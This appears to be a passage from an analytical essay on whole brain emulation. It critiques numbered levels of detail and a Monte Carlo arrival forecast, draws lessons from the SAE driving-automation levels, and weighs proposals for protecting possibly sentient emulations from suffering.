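The level number does not determine even how much computing power an emulation needs. In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom collect other people's estimates and assign most of them a level. They class an estimate that Bostrom made in 1998 as level 5, although it is only 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, 100,000 times less than the level 5 figure in their own 2008 table. That gap is larger than the one between the table's figures for levels 4 and 5. Bostrom had counted signals arriving at synapses, whereas the table counts calculations inside compartments.

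The scale is more misleading for models that mix levels. Suppose a model needs metabolites (level 6) in 1% of the brain and can use simple spiking neurons (level 4) everywhere else. By the 2008 figures, the 1% would take about 10<sup>23</sup> operations per second and the other 99% only about 10<sup>18</sup>. The model's average level would be 4.02, but it would need ten times as much computing power as a brain modelled entirely at level 5.

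### A forecast that calculates with levels

Sandberg later used the levels to estimate when WBE might arrive. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced each uncertain quantity with a random draw and ran the model 100,000 times, so that the spread of the results reflected the uncertainty in the guesses. Each run went through these steps:

1. Draw the level of detail that emulation requires. The average is around detailed electrophysiology (level 5), based on the workshop's consensus, with "a variance of one level".
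2. Work out the computing power that this level needs.
3. Draw a budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a future path for the price of computing, then find the year when the budget buys enough.
4. Draw a starting date for serious research within the next 30 years. Add a random time for scanning, centred on ten years, and a much more uncertain time for the neuroscience that turns a scan into a working model.
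5. Take the latest of the three dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

In the model, emulation had a 50% chance of arriving before 2064 and a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040, assuming it arrived at all. Hardware arrived last in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. These figures rest on guesses from 2014, and Sandberg advised taking them "with a great deal of salt". They are now more useful as an example of method than as a forecast.

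The first step treats ranked labels as if they were evenly spaced numbers. In a race, the winner might finish one second ahead of the second runner, who finishes a minute ahead of the third. The positions 1, 2 and 3 give the order but not the gaps, so averaging them can mislead. The gaps between levels of detail are also uneven. By the 2008 figures, going from level 5 to level 6 multiplies the computing power needed by 1,000, going from 6 to 7 multiplies it by 10, and going from 9 to 10 multiplies it by 10<sup>13</sup>.

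Most of this unevenness is harmless, because the model estimates each level's requirements separately. The even spacing affects only how likely each level is. Suppose the average is 5, the draws follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each draw is rounded to the nearest level. Level 5 then has a 38% probability, levels 4 and 6 have 24% each, and levels 3 and 7 have 6% each. A forecaster could have written these percentages directly, and they reasonably summarize what the workshop participants thought.

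However, the probabilities depend on how Fiala divided the list. Level 6 adds both metabolites and neurotransmitters. If Fiala had given each its own level, proteins would have moved from level 7 to level 8. With the same average and spread, the chance that emulation requires proteins or something finer would fall from 6.7% to 0.6% without any new evidence about brains.

A careful forecaster would notice this and widen the spread. But the forecaster would then be relying on a belief about brains, and the level numbers are only a way of recording that belief. It would be safer to state it directly, for example as a range of operations per second.

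Other guesses probably matter more than the spacing. When Sandberg ran the model with older data on computing costs, the share of runs in which computers never became good enough rose from 20% to 51%, and neuroscience replaced hardware as the most common bottleneck. The median date moved by only five years, to 2059.

Sandberg writes that simulations at roughly the level of proteins need 10<sup>27</sup> MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10<sup>33</sup> instructions per second, while the 2008 figure for level 7 is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The unit may just be mislabelled, but if the model itself contained such an error, it would matter far more than the spacing of the levels.

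The model also draws one level for the whole brain, so it cannot represent a mixed design like the one above. It assumes that the emulation runs in real time, but Sandberg notes that a slower emulation could be achieved earlier. At a thousandth of normal speed, a level 5 model would need 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, only ten times the 2008 figure for level 4 in real time.

### What self-driving cars can teach

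Numbered levels can also help people communicate. The best-known example is the six-level scale for driving automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering association.

| Level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The person does all the driving |
| 1 | The system either steers or controls the speed, and the person does the rest |
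| 2 | The system steers and controls the speed, and the person supervises |
| 3 | The system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over |
| 4 | The system does all the driving in certain conditions and can reach safety without help |
| 5 | The system can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could |

The SAE scale gave engineers, lawyers and journalists a common vocabulary for driving automation. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an SAE report for the standard's tenth anniversary, says that the shared terms first helped people learn about the technology, and that the standard later expanded to recognise the human roles in driving automation. The 2008 scales could do something similar for WBE. A funder learns much more from "we have a complete scan but no running model" than from "we are making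 progress on uploading".

SAE's levels are not stages. A summary sheet from 2014, SAE International's *Automated Driving*, states that they "imply no particular order of market introduction". The 2021 standard adds that the levels are not ranked by merit or technical sophistication. Driverless airport shuttles, for example, have been at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers. A Level 3 system that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build.

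The same summary sheet also uses the phrase "a step-wise progression through the levels", and the 2021 standard still contains a similar one. If people can write the disclaimer and still use the language of stages, it is understandable that readers of the 2008 scales do so too.

SAE International calls its levels of driving automation "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning they are names, not ranks. This slightly overstates the point, because the system does more at higher levels. But engineers won't necessarily build the levels in that order.

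SAE assigns a level of driving automation to each feature, not to the whole car. One car might offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 help on motorways, Level 3 driving in traffic jams and Level 4 parking. Modellers could improve the emulation scale in the same way, by assigning a level of detail to each part of a brain. An emulation might then have a cortex at level 4 and a brainstem at level 5.

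SAE also admits that, for simplicity, its scale combines how much of the driving a system does with the conditions in which it can do so. Under the standard, an accurate description should therefore give both the level and the conditions. A claim to have emulated a mouse at level 5 would be more useful with a list of the brain regions, behaviours and lengths of time it covers. The 2025 report on brain emulation goes further by using separate measures.

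Some of the boundaries between SAE levels correspond to real differences in what a person must do. A driver has to supervise the system at Level 2, but at Level 3 only has to respond when it asks for help. Adding proteins to a model that already includes metabolites makes no comparable difference to what anyone must do.

However, emulation should not copy SAE's way of assigning levels. The manufacturer chooses a level based on what it designed the system to do, and SAE considers it impractical to specify a complete test. A system designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it cannot handle. Assigning levels by design intent makes it clear who is supposed to do what in a car, but it would let an emulation company claim success on criterion 5 because it had meant to copy an individual, even if the copy did not resemble that person.

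### Milestones for funders and governments

The early success criteria make good milestones for funding. A funder could promise payment for a complete scan of a mouse brain (criterion 1b), and outside experts could check the images for gaps. The scan would be useful to neuroscientists even if nobody ran a model based on it.

A funder who paid only for the next criterion would neglect other useful work, including partial emulations such as BAAIWorm, which have no number.

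Some of the research that Sandberg and Bostrom recommend would not move a project up either scale. One proposal is to build a "gold standard" model at the finest possible resolution, simplify it, and see when the results start to differ. Another is to test reconstruction software on invented brains. A program generates a network of neurons and produces virtual slices of it, and researchers check whether the software recovers the original wiring, which they never fully know with real tissue. Both kinds of work would help researchers decide how much detail an emulation needs and how far to trust a scan, so a funding plan should list them separately from work that moves a project up the scales.

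Governments would take a risk by using the success criteria as an early warning system, because progress could be sudden if the necessary neuroscience arrives last. Sandberg warns that the breakthrough might then follow a long period of no apparent progress. A government that waited for criterion 4 before drafting laws might have very little time to do so.

The criteria also don't measure how many emulations exist or how fast they run. If computing power is already abundant when the first emulation works, a project could run many copies at once. In some of Sandberg's simulated futures, $1 million is enough to run billions of them. The number of copies could matter more to an economist or a regulator than whether each copy met criterion 4 or 5.

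### Who would a threshold leave out?

A law could forbid painful experiments on any emulation that met criterion 4. Inspectors could apply the rule fairly easily, since they would only have to check whether the emulation behaved and learned as its species normally does. Laws often draw lines across gradual changes, as when they let people vote at 18.

A 17-year-old who cannot vote still has legal protection from cruelty, but an emulation just below criterion 4 would have no protection from the experiments the law was meant to prevent.

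Partial emulations show the problem most clearly. Suppose researchers emulate the parts of a mouse's brain that process pain, and enough of the rest to produce something like waking activity, but leave out the capacity to form memories. The emulation fails criterion 4, but that does not settle whether it can suffer, and theories of consciousness differ on the question. If it can suffer, its inability to learn does not make the pain any less bad.

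A low score could even mean that an emulation needs more care. Gizmodo quotes a warning that the first machines to meet minimal conditions for consciousness would have all kinds of deficits, would experience them, and would have no representatives on any ethics committee. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that flawed early scans might lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". According to the article, switching these emulations off might be unethical, and it is uncertain whether researchers could store them while trying to make a better version.

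A threshold based on the level of detail would work no better. If the law protected only emulations at level 5 or finer, a company could avoid it by using a level 4 model that behaved in the same way. The level could also change while the emulation was running because, as Linssen and Koene point out, an operator could replace all the neurons of one type with simpler or more detailed versions. If an operator simplified the neurons overnight to save money, the emulation would lose its legal protection until the detail was restored.

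### Assuming the most

Sandberg proposes a principle of assuming the most. Since nobody knows whether software can suffer, he suggested to Gizmodo that the safest course might be to treat every emulation as capable of whatever mental processes the original has. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. For example, if an operation on a live mouse would require an anaesthetic, the same operation on an emulated mouse should require a simulated anaesthetic.

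The principle does not need discrete levels, because it depends on what the original could feel rather than on how much of the original's behaviour the copy has reproduced so far. The emulated mouse that cannot form memories would get the benefit of the doubt, although it fails criterion 4.

The principle is harder to apply to smaller pieces of a brain. An emulation of one mouse neuron should not get the protection due to a whole mouse, because a single living neuron presumably feels nothing. The protection due to a partial emulation therefore depends on what the matching piece of a living brain could feel by itself, and neuroscientists cannot say exactly what that is. It is also unclear how the principle applies to simulations like Izhikevich's from 2005, which had as many neurons as a human brain but was not a copy of any particular person's brain.

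Assuming the most also has a drawback, because researchers might have to give full protection to many models that feel nothing. Virtual test animals are attractive partly because they could replace live ones. If the rules for both were equally strict, a laboratory might have less reason to switch, and would then experiment on more animals that can certainly suffer.

A graded version would weigh the possible harm by its probability. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an emulated mouse suffers as a live mouse would, and a company runs a million copies of the same painful experiment. The expected harm is the same as for 10,000 live mice. This approach needs no levels either, and under it even a small chance of suffering matters when emulations are easy to copy. But nobody can yet show that the right figure is 1% rather than 0.01%, which would reduce the total to 100 mice, so an ethics committee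 would still have to decide how cautious to be.

### Preventing suffering by design

The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley propose a three-part strategy called Access Monitor Prevent, which aims to prevent digital suffering by restricting which systems people may create.

"Access" means knowing what a system experiences. Developers would be allowed to create an advanced digital system only if a series of small replacements could, in principle, connect it to a normally functioning human without changing the fine-grained functional organisation at any step. Nobody would have to carry out the replacements. Saad and Bradley argue that such a system would have experiences similar to the human's, if it had any.

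They base this on Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument, a companion to the argument about fading experience. Suppose that the human sees red and the digital system at the end of the series sees green. Somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. If an experimenter switched someone back and forth between the two, the person's experience would flip between the two colours. But the person would insist that nothing had changed, because their functional organisation would stay the same. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person could miss something so obvious.

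Developers would then monitor the system's functional states and prevent it from entering any state that is a sign of suffering in humans, perhaps by shielding it from certain stimuli.

WBE fits this proposal well, because a good emulation has a human brain's organisation by design. Most other designs would fail the test, so Saad and Bradley would not allow them once they were advanced enough to be serious candidates for consciousness.

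The proposal sets one requirement instead of numbered levels like the eleven in Fiala's list. An emulation's organisation has to match the brain's at whatever grain determines behaviour. This requirement is all-or-nothing, which makes it awkward for partial emulations. If developers left out the brain's "pain center" to prevent suffering, the result would no longer match a normal human brain, and the rule would forbid it. The rule could prevent suffering in advanced partial emulations by stopping people from making them, but it would not settle how to treat one that already existed.

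Animals are another gap, because no series of steps that preserves functional organisation leads from a human to a mouse. The proposal forbids an emulated mouse if it counts as "advanced" and otherwise does not cover it. Saad and Bradley leave the exact boundary open and leave an extension to animals for future work. The first whole brain emulations will almost certainly be of animals, so they would be the first to need that extension.

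Saad and Bradley also consider relaxing the test so that a system could match a human at a coarser grain. This might allow emulations that are simpler or less prone to suffering. But a coarse enough description would connect a human to a laptop, and the argument about experience would prove nothing. The proposal doesn't need a scale of levels, but someone would still have to decide how far to relax the test, and how far developers could go is an open question.

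In practice, developers would have to show that a system passed before they built it. They could not build the whole series to find out, because that would create the minds they were supposed to check first.

### Minimum fidelity rules

Linssen and Koene call for legal and ethical standards that include a "minimum acceptable fidelity" for emulated people. They imagine companies selling emulations of different quality at different prices. The cheaper ones might make people prone to mental disorders, or cause disorders that do not occur in nature. Long-term simulation at too low a fidelity could also damage someone, and the company running it might be liable. Competition might lower prices, but in the meantime people who could not afford a good emulation might have to live with impairments that richer people avoided.

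A minimum standard needs pass marks but not levels. A regulator might require an emulation to recall at least 95% of the personal memories that the original could recall in the same test. The figure would be a convention, like a speed limit, and the regulator could change it without changing the standards for language or movement.

A rule requiring "at least level 5" would be easier to check but worse for the people it was meant to protect, because it would allow a level 5 emulation that had lost half its memories and forbid a level 4 emulation that passed every test.

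A minimum fidelity standard must also not serve as a threshold for moral protection. Building regulations set out what a builder must do to make a house safe. If a house falls short, the builder is at fault, and its residents keep their rights. Likewise, if an emulation falls short of a fidelity standard, its developers should be held at fault, and the emulation should not lose any moral protection.

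The tests measure different things. An emulation that had lost all the original's memories would score badly on fidelity but might still feel pain as intensely as the original did. A court could use the low score as evidence against the company, but not as a reason to deny the emulation pain relief or switch it off.
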